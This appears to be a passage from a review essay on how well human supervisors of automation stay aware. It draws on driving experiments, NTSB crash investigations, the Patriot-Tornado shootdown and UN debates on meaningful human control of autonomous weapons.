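In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise, and the automation braked for the obstacle. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest glance, at the centre of the steering wheel, lasted 39.6 seconds. Another driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the automatic braking started.

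In the other two experiments, the automation neither braked nor gave a warning. One group of 16 read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to intervene. The other 60 had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, with a video of a driver having to avoid an obstacle the car did not detect. All 76 received reminders when they looked away too much, and half of those with the longer training also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Twenty-one of the 76 crashed.

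| Instruction | Obstacle | Hands on the wheel required | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Dummy car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Dummy car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

That is 28 percent, although with so few drivers the rate for similar people in the same test could range from about 19 to 39 percent. The reminders made drivers look at the road far more than those in the first experiment did, but they did not prevent the crashes. All five drivers who hit the bag after reading the manual had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

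The hands-on-wheel rule did not help either. With the rule, 9 of the 30 trained drivers crashed, compared with 7 of 30 without it. The sample is too small to show that the rule is useless, since the results are compatible with its preventing as many as 16 crashes per 100 drivers or causing as many as 29. But seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the rule had their hands on the wheel shortly beforehand, so a sensor in the steering wheel clearly cannot establish that a driver is about to steer.

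Gaze was somewhat more informative. The published percentages imply that nine of the 60 trained drivers looked away at least briefly in the last five seconds, and that six of those nine crashed, compared with ten of the 51 who did not look away. Looking away was therefore a strong warning sign, but ten of the 16 trained drivers who crashed did not look away in those five seconds, so a gaze monitor would have classified them as attentive.

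### What the drivers did not know

Victor and colleagues argue that these drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. Several said afterwards that they had trusted the car. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

The missing knowledge, how the car would act, belongs to the projection level of SA. A driver could have correctly identified what was in the lane ahead but been wrong about what the car would do about it. That driver would have scored well on a test that covered only the road, even seconds before the crash. The training should have taught drivers what the car would do, but some seem to have learned the opposite from thirty minutes of faultless driving.

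This explanation probably does not cover every crash. Ten of the 21 drivers said they had not noticed the obstacle before the car in front swerved, even though their eyes were on the road when it came into view. They may have looked without seeing it, which would be a failure of perception. Victor and colleagues mention this possibility but think a wrong expectation is more likely.

The trust ratings are also weaker evidence than they appear, because drivers gave them after the event. Knowing the outcome can bias these ratings, as it biases self-ratings of awareness. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking drivers, before the obstacle appeared, what they expected the car to do, but the question might warn them.

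The setting may also have affected the crash rate. Some drivers said this was a controlled test and that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed after reading the manual said they had deliberately not intervened. There was no other traffic, and two test leaders sat in the car, one as a safety driver. People might react sooner to a real car on a public road. But these drivers had been supervising for only half an hour and knew someone was observing them, which should have made them more alert than a commuter.

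### Where the seconds went

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video recordings of the 76 drivers to build a timeline of when each one showed surprise, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The timeline ends with two groups, drivers who rated their trust high and drivers who rated it low.

| Seconds before reaching the obstacle | Event |
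|---|---|
| 11 | The obstacle comes into view over a crest |
| 8 | The car in front hides it again |
| 7.5 | The median driver shows surprise |
| 3.5 | The car in front starts to swerve |
| 2.5 | The obstacle is fully visible |
| 1.9 | The median low-trust driver starts to steer |
| 1.1 | The median high-trust driver starts to steer |

Every driver who avoided the obstacle had started to steer at least a second before reaching it. Drivers who noticed the obstacle when it first appeared therefore had about ten seconds to respond, while those who did not had only about two. Awareness can thus give a person several more seconds to respond, as well as speed up the response itself.

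Many drivers did not use those extra seconds. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time, but high-trust drivers were slower to put their hands on the wheel and to steer. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, compared with 21 of the 46 high-trust drivers. A third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and almost half never steered.

Noticing the obstacle sooner did not prevent crashes either. Among the trained drivers, the median surprise reaction came two seconds earlier for the dummy car than for the bag, presumably because the dummy was bigger. But drivers did not steer significantly earlier, and 8 of 30 hit each obstacle. They seem to have been delayed mainly between noticing and acting, while they waited for the car to do something. However, among high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, so slow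 noticing may have contributed. One person judged the timing of these reactions from video, and facial expressions can be hard to read.

A physical cue may explain some of the timing. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows on the retina, an effect called looming. For an obstacle of width W at distance d, approached at speed v, the image grows at a rate of approximately

W × v / d²

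Suppose a driver reacts when looming, the rate at which an object's visual angle grows, reaches 0.01 radians per second. At 70 kilometres an hour, a driver with a clear view would react to a car 1.8 metres wide from 59 metres away, with 3.0 seconds left before impact. The driver would react to a bag 0.6 metres wide from 34 metres away, with 1.8 seconds left. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the automation to act accept more looming before they respond. If such a driver waited until the rate was twice as high, they would react to the car with 2.2 seconds left instead of 3.0. That delay is about as long as the one between the low-trust and high-trust drivers.

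In Safe-D (2021), a report on driving experiments and data from real crashes and near-crashes, models based on looming matched drivers' responses better than models based on a standard reaction time. The report also found that drivers' decisions depended heavily on how far from the road they had last glanced. In the final seconds, a driver may respond to an expanding image before they could answer any question about it. A probe score could therefore measure what the driver knew reasonably well but predict poorly when they would brake.

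### Half an hour of warning signs

A driver's behaviour earlier in the journey may indicate crash risk better than their gaze in the last few seconds. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, analysed the full 30 minutes of driving for 54 drivers from the test-track experiments. Drivers were more likely to crash if they spent too little time looking at the road ahead, kept their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road, or responded slowly to attention reminders. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70 percent of the drivers who crashed had spent little time looking ahead.

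The first two patterns are almost opposites, so a score based only on how much drivers looked at the road would rate one kind of risky driver as excellent. A driver who stares fixedly at the centre may have stopped checking anything else, or may be looking ahead without thinking about what they see.

The reminders work rather like the ready prompt in SPAM, since a slow reaction could mean that the person is absorbed in something else. A drone system could record reaction times to the messages it already sends. This measure would be harder to use with an operator who needs few reminders.

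An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying the drivers who had crashed. Tivesten and colleagues say that a car with an eye tracker could run it in real time and switch off some of the automation for a driver who was not engaged enough. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a measurement made before a failure can predict an individual's outcome. But the researchers developed the algorithm with these same drivers, who had at most 21 crashes. With several gaze measures and several thresholds for each, it is fairly easy to find a combination that fits so few crashes, so the algorithm would have to be tested on new drivers to show how well it predicts.

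Even if the algorithm predicts crashes, it may not measure awareness. Trust in the car may lead people to look around more, respond less urgently to reminders and wait longer to steer. This hardly matters for preventing crashes, because a warning sign can be useful without being a cause, but it matters to a designer who hopes to make drivers safer by making them look at the road. The reminders in these experiments made drivers look at the road without clearly making them safer.

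### How much evidence there is

The three Volvo papers describe the same set of drivers, 76 of whom had to avoid the obstacle themselves. Adding the 27 people in Wan and colleagues' analysis and the 20 in Araluce and colleagues' simulator gives 123 people in three independent groups. All of them had only seconds to act, and researchers had recorded their eye movements beforehand. Only the drivers in the Volvo and Araluce groups faced something they could collide with.

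None of these experiments asked people probe questions just before the failure and then checked whether those who answered correctly were the ones who recovered. Ding and colleagues asked their 48 drivers SAGAT questions, but only after each journey, when the drivers had already met the hazard. Good answers may therefore be a result of having dealt with the hazard rather than a sign of awareness that helped drivers deal with it.

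A practical reason for the gap is that stopping a simulation to ask about an obstacle alerts the driver to it, and a failure fully surprises a person only once. Most participants therefore provide a single result, such as crash or no crash, so studies need large samples. If the true correlation between awareness and recovery were 0.26, the average across the larger collection of studies, a one-tailed test would detect it about three times in four with 76 people, but little more than one time in three with 27.

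A failure may still surprise people who have already experienced one. Fifteen minutes before the drivers who read the manual reached the bag, their car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 did not steer back, and the car eventually returned by itself. Five then hit the bag. The drift evidently did not prepare everyone for another failure, perhaps because the car had corrected its own mistake. Researchers might therefore be able to get more than one useful result from each person if the failures were different enough.

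There is even less evidence from outside driving. Linkov and Vanžura found a lack of research on the SA of people who drive cars remotely. Drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's most automated condition had 30 seconds to veto a weapon launch, but only three operators were in that condition. Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear crews faced a failure, but the analysis compared degrees of automation and did not test whether the better-informed crews in each condition recovered sooner. Air traffic controllers have answered SPAM questions in many simulations, but the outcome measured is usually how well they manage traffic over a whole session.

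Researchers could test this with the kind of experiment Smith and colleagues ran, which combined regular probes with autopilot failures on a simulated flight deck. Comparing each person's last score before a failure with how quickly they regained control would give several results per participant. However, people who know that the autopilot fails regularly are much better prepared than an operator in the fortieth minute of a quiet search.

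## What accident investigations show

Accident reports describe operators who had no idea that a failure was coming, a condition that is hard to create in an experiment. Cars now record enough about themselves and their drivers for investigators to often reconstruct the final seconds before a crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this for three fatal crashes in which a person was supervising a car that steered itself. A British inquiry examined a fourth case, in which a US missile battery shot down a British aircraft.

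An operator may fail to look, may look but misunderstand, or may understand but lack the time or authority to act. A measure that detects one of these failures can easily miss another.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The job of the operator in the driver's seat was to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's logs with video of the operator.

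| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian 107 metres ahead, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve; the software predicts that the "vehicle" will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The software reclassifies the pedestrian as a bicycle | Looking down |
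| 1.2 | The software calculates that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking and gives no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holds back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Travels at 63 km/h | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay before braking because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

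The car needed about two seconds to stop under full braking. By the time the software calculated that a collision was imminent, it was too late to stop, and an operator who waited for the alert would have had a fifth of a second to respond before impact. The NTSB estimates that an operator who was watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

This operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

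A gaze monitor would have raised an alarm, but whether it came in time would have depended on the monitor's design. Many monitors sound after a single long glance. The operator's last glance down lasted about five seconds, so a five-second timer would have sounded roughly when she looked up. A monitor that tracked repeated glances could have warned her earlier, because she looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, seven of them for at least three seconds. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers.

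She would have passed other assessments, which test what a person can do but give little evidence of what the person does on an ordinary night. She had completed three weeks of training, which included tests and practice with dummy pedestrians, had supervised the car on this route 73 times, and had received a performance award from the company. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the car warned her that it was handing back control, and she took over three seconds later, so she would have passed a takeover test that gave a warning. She might also have passed freeze probes, because she would probably have put the phone away with a researcher in the car.

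### San Antonio, 2024

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on certain highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks their gaze, and the car alerts them if they look away for five seconds.

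On 24 February 2024, one of these cars, a Ford travelling at 120 km/h in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. It was night, but the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. His gaze in the last five seconds was as follows, with distances that assume a constant speed.

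| Seconds before impact | Driver's gaze | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 167 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 m |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 107 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 40 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 m |

According to this sequence, he looked at the road for one second out of five, although another passage of the same report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds. The monitoring software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its timer restarted whenever it detected a glance at the road, even one as short as 0.2 seconds.

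The car had alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including the long glances that triggered those alerts. A monitor that added up short glances would have raised an alarm, and the NTSB has recommended that Ford build one. Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, already requires such a monitor for its top ratings.

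The task was harder than the 12-second view suggests, because a distant car looks much the same whether or not it is moving. The NTSB thinks the main clue would have been looming, the growth of the car's image as the driver approached. A driver who reacts when the image of a car 1.75 metres wide grows at 0.01 radians per second would react about 76 metres away, with 2.3 seconds left. That is enough time to steer, but not if the driver spends most of it looking at a screen. This driver looked at the road for only 0.6 of those 2.3 seconds.

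The driver would probably have rated his own situational awareness as adequate. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all", but about two weeks later he told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

The driver may also have misunderstood the car. Above 105 km/h, its cruise control does not slow for vehicles it has never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, but the owner's manual does not mention it. The NTSB concludes that the driver understood the system's limitations, partly because he had owned the car from new and driven it about 19,000 kilometres, but that experience is weak evidence that he knew about this one. A better test would be to ask what the car does when it approaches a stopped vehicle at 120 km/h, and many attentive owners might get that wrong.

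### Philadelphia, 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped car in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of those two cars. This time, the gaze-monitoring software recorded the Mach-E driver's eyes on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before the crash and rated her as attentive with high confidence.

However, the camera also took one photograph, two seconds before impact, which shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver in the same model look at a phone held in that position, and the software classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time. Adding up her glances would not have helped, because the software would have counted each look at the phone as a look at the road.

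She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. The monitor was not designed to detect impairment.

Her car was travelling at 116 km/h in a work zone with a limit of 72. At that speed she could see the stopped cars for at most five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the limit. Comparing the car's speed with the limit would have given a warning that her gaze did not. Even the normal limit of 89 km/h, which was still on the car's outdated map, would have been enough for that warning. This comparison measures how much time a driver has, regardless of what the driver knows.

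The Ford's driver may have had even less than five seconds to respond. A Hyundai ahead of her may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them, but the NTSB could not determine this because the Ford's main automation module kept only two seconds of data before the crash. The Hyundai's driver then lost control and hit the barriers. She had evidently understood the danger, and a situational awareness probe at that moment would have given her a full score, but she seems to have had too little time to respond safely.

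### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery's crew were watching their radar for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. Their system sent the aircraft a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that the battery's crew had 60 seconds to decide.

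This crew were paying attention, but they misunderstood what they saw. An eye tracker would have shown them looking at the right symbol, and they would probably have rated their awareness highly. They also agreed with the machine, so a measure of shared awareness that counted only agreement would have given them a good score. In a simulator, their score on a freeze probe asking "What is this track?" would depend on whether the answer key came from the battery's log, which says "anti-radiation missile", or the simulator's, which says "friendly aircraft".

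Questions about the software's limits had the best chance of revealing the danger beforehand. According to the ministry's summary, quoted in the online forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. A researcher could have asked crews which friendly aircraft the system might label as missiles, or staged a descending aircraft that did not answer the query. If every crew fired, the fault would lie in the criteria or the training, and replacing the crew would not help.

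Even a crew that doubted the symbol might still have fired. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was operating in autonomous mode and links this to the state of the battery's communications equipment. Since the crew launched the missile themselves, "autonomous" here probably means that the battery was working without its usual links to other units. If so, a crew that suspected a mistake would have had a minute to check it with little outside help, while believing that a missile might be about to hit them. They could have held fire, but they might have been killed if their doubt was mistaken.

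The Tornado's crew could not warn them either, because the equipment that answers the query appeared to the airmen to be working. The inquiry suspected a power failure in it. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, listed this failure among several contributory factors and said no single cause was to blame.

### Explanation or hindsight?

Dekker's objection to "loss of situational awareness" applies most directly to accident reports. If an investigator's only evidence that an operator was unaware of a hazard is that the operator did not respond to it, the investigator can't use that lack of awareness to explain the lack of response.

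The NTSB sometimes infers that a driver was disengaged from the driver's failure to respond. It says that the Philadelphia driver's lack of response indicated "significant disengagement from the driving task". It also says that it based its findings of disengagement in some earlier crashes on drivers' failure to respond to obvious hazards.

Recordings can show what an operator was doing whether or not an accident follows. If the pedestrian in Tempe had turned back to the kerb, the video and streaming records would still show that the operator spent a third of the drive looking away. The records also contradict her account. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

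The San Antonio gaze log passes the same test. In the Philadelphia case, neither the alcohol result nor the photograph depends on the crash having happened. The driver was probably using a phone, but the evidence for this is much weaker than in Tempe. The photograph shows only part of an object, phone records show no call or text at the time, and investigators never obtained the phone.

In the Patriot case, the evidence supports Dekker. The symbol, the missing reply and the broad criteria explain why the crew thought they were under attack, and a designer would learn nothing more from hearing that the crew had lost situational awareness.

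Recordings also give better evidence that people looked away than of why they did. The NTSB blames overreliance on automation or complacency in all three car crashes. It cites road studies in which drivers used devices more and looked away for longer when this kind of automation was on, so the explanation is plausible for drivers in general. But nobody compared these three people's behaviour with how they drove without automation, and some of them might have used their phones or screens anyway.

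Hindsight can also distort estimates of what an attentive person would have done. In a visibility test in Tempe, a police officer driving towards the site at 8 km/h could see a colleague standing there with a bicycle from 194 metres away. An operator travelling nine times as fast and expecting an empty road would probably notice a pedestrian later. The NTSB cites experiments in which people looked for hazards in very short clips of driving. When half the clips contained a hazard, people judged them with 80 percent accuracy from less than half a second of video. In another experiment, only 1 percent of clips contained a hazard, and people missed 57 percent of the hazards.

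Other road users provide fairer evidence of whether a crash was avoidable, because they didn't know what was coming either. In San Antonio, a driver ahead of the Ford met the same stopped Honda and narrowly avoided it by changing lanes. This supports the NTSB's view that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, but it is only one driver's experience.

Investigators also see only the trips that ended in an accident, so they can't tell how often an alarm would sound on trips that would have ended safely. Uber's footage could have helped show this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company's checks identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. But Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so it is impossible to work out how common violations were.

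## What meaningful human control requires of an operator's awareness

Uber's operator in Tempe had a brake pedal, three weeks of training and orders to intervene. The Patriot crew launched the missile themselves. Both formally had control of their machines. Whether that control was meaningful depends on which account of the term one accepts, and the accounts disagree mainly about who has to know what, and when.

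### What campaigners and scholars ask for

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013. Its memorandum for diplomats from that year, *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls for people who plan or carry out an attack to have adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a particular target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person must then start the attack with a positive action, and those responsible must answer for the outcome.

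The invented drone mission would fail the requirements for information and for action. The screen does not show why the software labelled the truck a launcher, and the coordinates go out unless the operator stops them. But even an operator with all the information Article 36 asks for could fail to take it in, as the driver in San Antonio failed to take in a car in clear view for 12 seconds. An inspector could check whether the information is on the screen, but finding out whether the operator took it in would require a measure of SA.

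*Guidelines for the Human Control of Weapons Systems* (2018), by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, requires a commander or operator to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" for every attack. They must also notice and respond to changes since the planning stage, have time to think about the target and be able to abort the attack quickly. Sharkey ranks weapons by how much the person decides. The drone mission falls on the second-lowest of his five levels, where software selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it. Sharkey rejects this level of control because it encourages people to accept whatever target the software selects.

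The word "full" makes this standard hard to test. An operator with a 95 percent chance of answering each of 20 independent probes correctly will get all 20 right only 36 percent of the time. Taken literally, the standard would disqualify almost everyone. If "full" means "enough", someone has to decide how much awareness is enough, and the guidelines give no figure.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre ask for less in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They say operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. They also require the weapon to be properly designed and tested, and the operators to be trained. They point out that people have used weapons without real-time awareness of the target area since the invention of the catapult.

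The objection to Sharkey is fair, but a catapult crew at least chose what to aim at. Article 36's *Comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) as saying that autonomous weapons differ because the user does not choose, "or even know", the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. An informed decision to use such a weapon has to rest on knowledge of what it tends to do.

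Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a more abstract account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

- **Tracking** means that the whole system, including its people, responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The fact that the truck belongs to a farmer is a reason not to strike it, so a system that would strike it anyway fails this condition.
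- **Tracing** means that at least one person who designed or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracing does not require the operator to be the one who understands, but it is hard to satisfy when knowledge is split between people. An engineer may know that the software confuses pipe with missiles without knowing that anyone is using it over farmland, while the operator knows where it is being used but is unaware of this error. Their combined knowledge would score well on a measure of distributed SA, even though neither understands the danger.

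In *Meaningful Human Control: Actionable Properties for AI System Development* (2022), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned these conditions into four properties that engineers can work with. First, people should specify the situations in which the system may morally operate, and the system should stay within them. Second, the people and the AI should have adequate and compatible representations of each other and of the situation. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

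The property about representations is the closest to situational awareness, and questions about a drone's mode, goal and limits would test whether the operator understands the drone. The machine's representation of the human also matters. In San Antonio, the car represented its supervisor poorly, since its monitor rated the driver as attentive when he was mostly looking at the centre screen.

| Account | Who has to be aware | Of what | When |
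|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Planners and operator | Target area, reason for the target, mission, effects | Before a person starts the attack |
| Sharkey | Commander or operator | Everything relevant in the target area, including changes | During every attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Operator | Enough about target, weapon and context to judge lawfulness | When deciding to use the weapon |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | At least one designer or user | Capabilities, possible effects, own responsibility | At any stage |
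| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | People and the AI | Each other and the situation | Throughout use |

### Knowing everything and controlling nothing

A perfect SA score alone would satisfy none of these accounts. The drone operator might see the false label at once, recognise the pipe and know exactly when the coordinates will go out. But if only a senior officer may cancel, and that officer takes two minutes to answer the radio, the coordinates will go out anyway. The Hyundai driver in Philadelphia also seems to have had too little time to intervene.

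The property that ties responsibility to ability and authority rules out blaming an operator for a strike they foresaw but could not prevent. It also implies that an assessor should record who may cancel a strike and how long permission takes, as well as what the operator knows. An SA test that measures only what the operator knows could make a powerless operator look like a good safeguard.

### Control exercised beforehand

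People can also control a weapon by limiting it before launch. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) divide control measures into limits on how a weapon may be used, controls on the environment it works in, and human supervision. Only supervision depends on what an operator knows while the weapon is running.

Some invented figures show how much the other measures can achieve. Suppose the drones film 600 civilian vehicles in a shift, and the software wrongly labels one civilian vehicle in 2,000 as a launcher. The chance of at least one false label is

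1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁶⁰⁰

or about 26 percent. An operator who catches 60 percent of false labels in time would reduce the chance of sending out false coordinates to about 11 percent. If the commander instead confined the drones to a closed military road, where only 20 civilian vehicles ever stray, the chance would be 1 percent with nobody watching. Allowing only one strike before the drones need new authorisation would also limit the damage from a mistake that the software keeps repeating.

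The commander would still need awareness, but before launch and of different things, namely the error rate, the expected traffic and how far the drones can stray. A researcher could ask about all of these then without interrupting the operation. Control therefore requires somebody to be aware at some point, but not always the operator at the moment of action.

Such limits depend on the beliefs behind them being accurate. If refugees start using the closed road an hour after launch and 600 civilian vehicles pass, the chance of a false label rises back to 26 percent. Someone has to notice that the road is no longer empty and be able to recall the drones. Much of the argument at the United Nations has concerned whether states have a duty to keep this ability.

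### The UN draft and its measures

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on possible elements of an international instrument, using a draft that its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not use the word "meaningful". (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and recommends measures to ensure it, several of which bear on awareness:

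- Those responsible for the weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- Operators have understandable interfaces and training in what the weapon can and cannot do.
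- States take steps to prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

None of these specifies a measure of SA or a minimum score. Timely deactivation is the closest to a testable standard, since "timely" presumably means within the time budget. But a weapon that switches itself off after an hour could meet that standard even if its operator knew nothing.

Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) reports that the experts also debated the meaning of the central phrase at their session of September 2025. Pakistan proposed distinguishing judgement from control at that session, and a South Korean magazine article, Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), explains the distinction. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control means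 being able to act on those decisions, for example by stopping an attack or changing its target. Probes can test much of the knowledge that judgement requires, but control in this sense depends on the equipment, the time available and the chain of command.

### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, quoted in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), defines these weapons as those that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A weapon whose operator has a veto would therefore still seem to meet the definition if it can attack when nobody uses the veto. The hypothetical drones would probably fall outside the definition as long as the people on the strike team decide whether to fire. If a missile launched automatically on the drones' coordinates,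 the drones and the missile together would probably fall within it.

The central requirement remained, but several safeguards were cut. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) and Hankyoreh 21 describe the cuts. The Chair's summary of what remained appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the session.

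| Subject | Drafts, December 2025 to July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Prohibition removed |
| Number of engagements | Limited | Limit removed |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required in the 2026 drafts | Removed |
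| Understanding of the weapon | States ensure that people understand its capabilities, limits and effects | People can understand its use and anticipated effects |

The last row matters most for measuring awareness. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records the Chair presenting a revised draft on 3 September. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new wording would ensure only that people can understand. Probes could have tested whether operators actually understood the weapon, as the older wording required. Under the newer wording, a state need only establish that they can understand it, and a good manual and a clear display might be enough for that.

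Campaigners had wanted to strengthen this part of the text. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots called users' functional understanding of a weapon "a key component of meaningful human control". The deleted reference to explainability would have supported this. Hankyoreh 21 reports that a University of Nottingham delegate defined explainability as understanding the weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions. Russia, India and Israel had objected that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear.

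It is less certain what happened to the rule on mission parameters. Paragraph 36 of the July draft required human judgement and control and set out measures for carrying out that requirement. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, lists four of these measures: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, a rule that only people can change targets and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The Chair later split this material across several paragraphs and deleted others, which changed the numbering. By the last day, paragraph 36 seems to have contained only the measures.

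Hankyoreh 21 lists the rule on mission parameters among the deletions. But according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the meeting hours before the group adopted the report that it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within parameters a human had already authorised. Either the rule was removed that evening or it survived in a weaker form that the magazine counted as a deletion. The difference matters because an operator who knew the drone's search area at launch would no longer know it if the drone could change the area itself.

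### Who wants what from the person in charge

Several governments reject any duty of constant, direct control. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore said that a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully when threats approach an air-defence system within seconds. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Canada said that control can be direct or indirect, and can come before or during an attack. Türkiye said that the report creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict.

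The experiments on takeovers support Singapore's point about time. A person who has only seconds to notice, understand and veto a mistake is a weak safeguard, however attentive they are. But that argument doesn't show control beforehand is good enough. It could equally be a reason to restrict such a weapon to situations where mistakes would harm nobody, such as defence against incoming missiles over open sea.

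Few of the governments that want stronger rules ask for constant direct control. Ireland proposed wording that expressly denied any duty to exercise such control but required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement while the weapon operates. Norway supported this, explaining that if the law requires a judgement at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. It cited the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires people to reassess when circumstances change.

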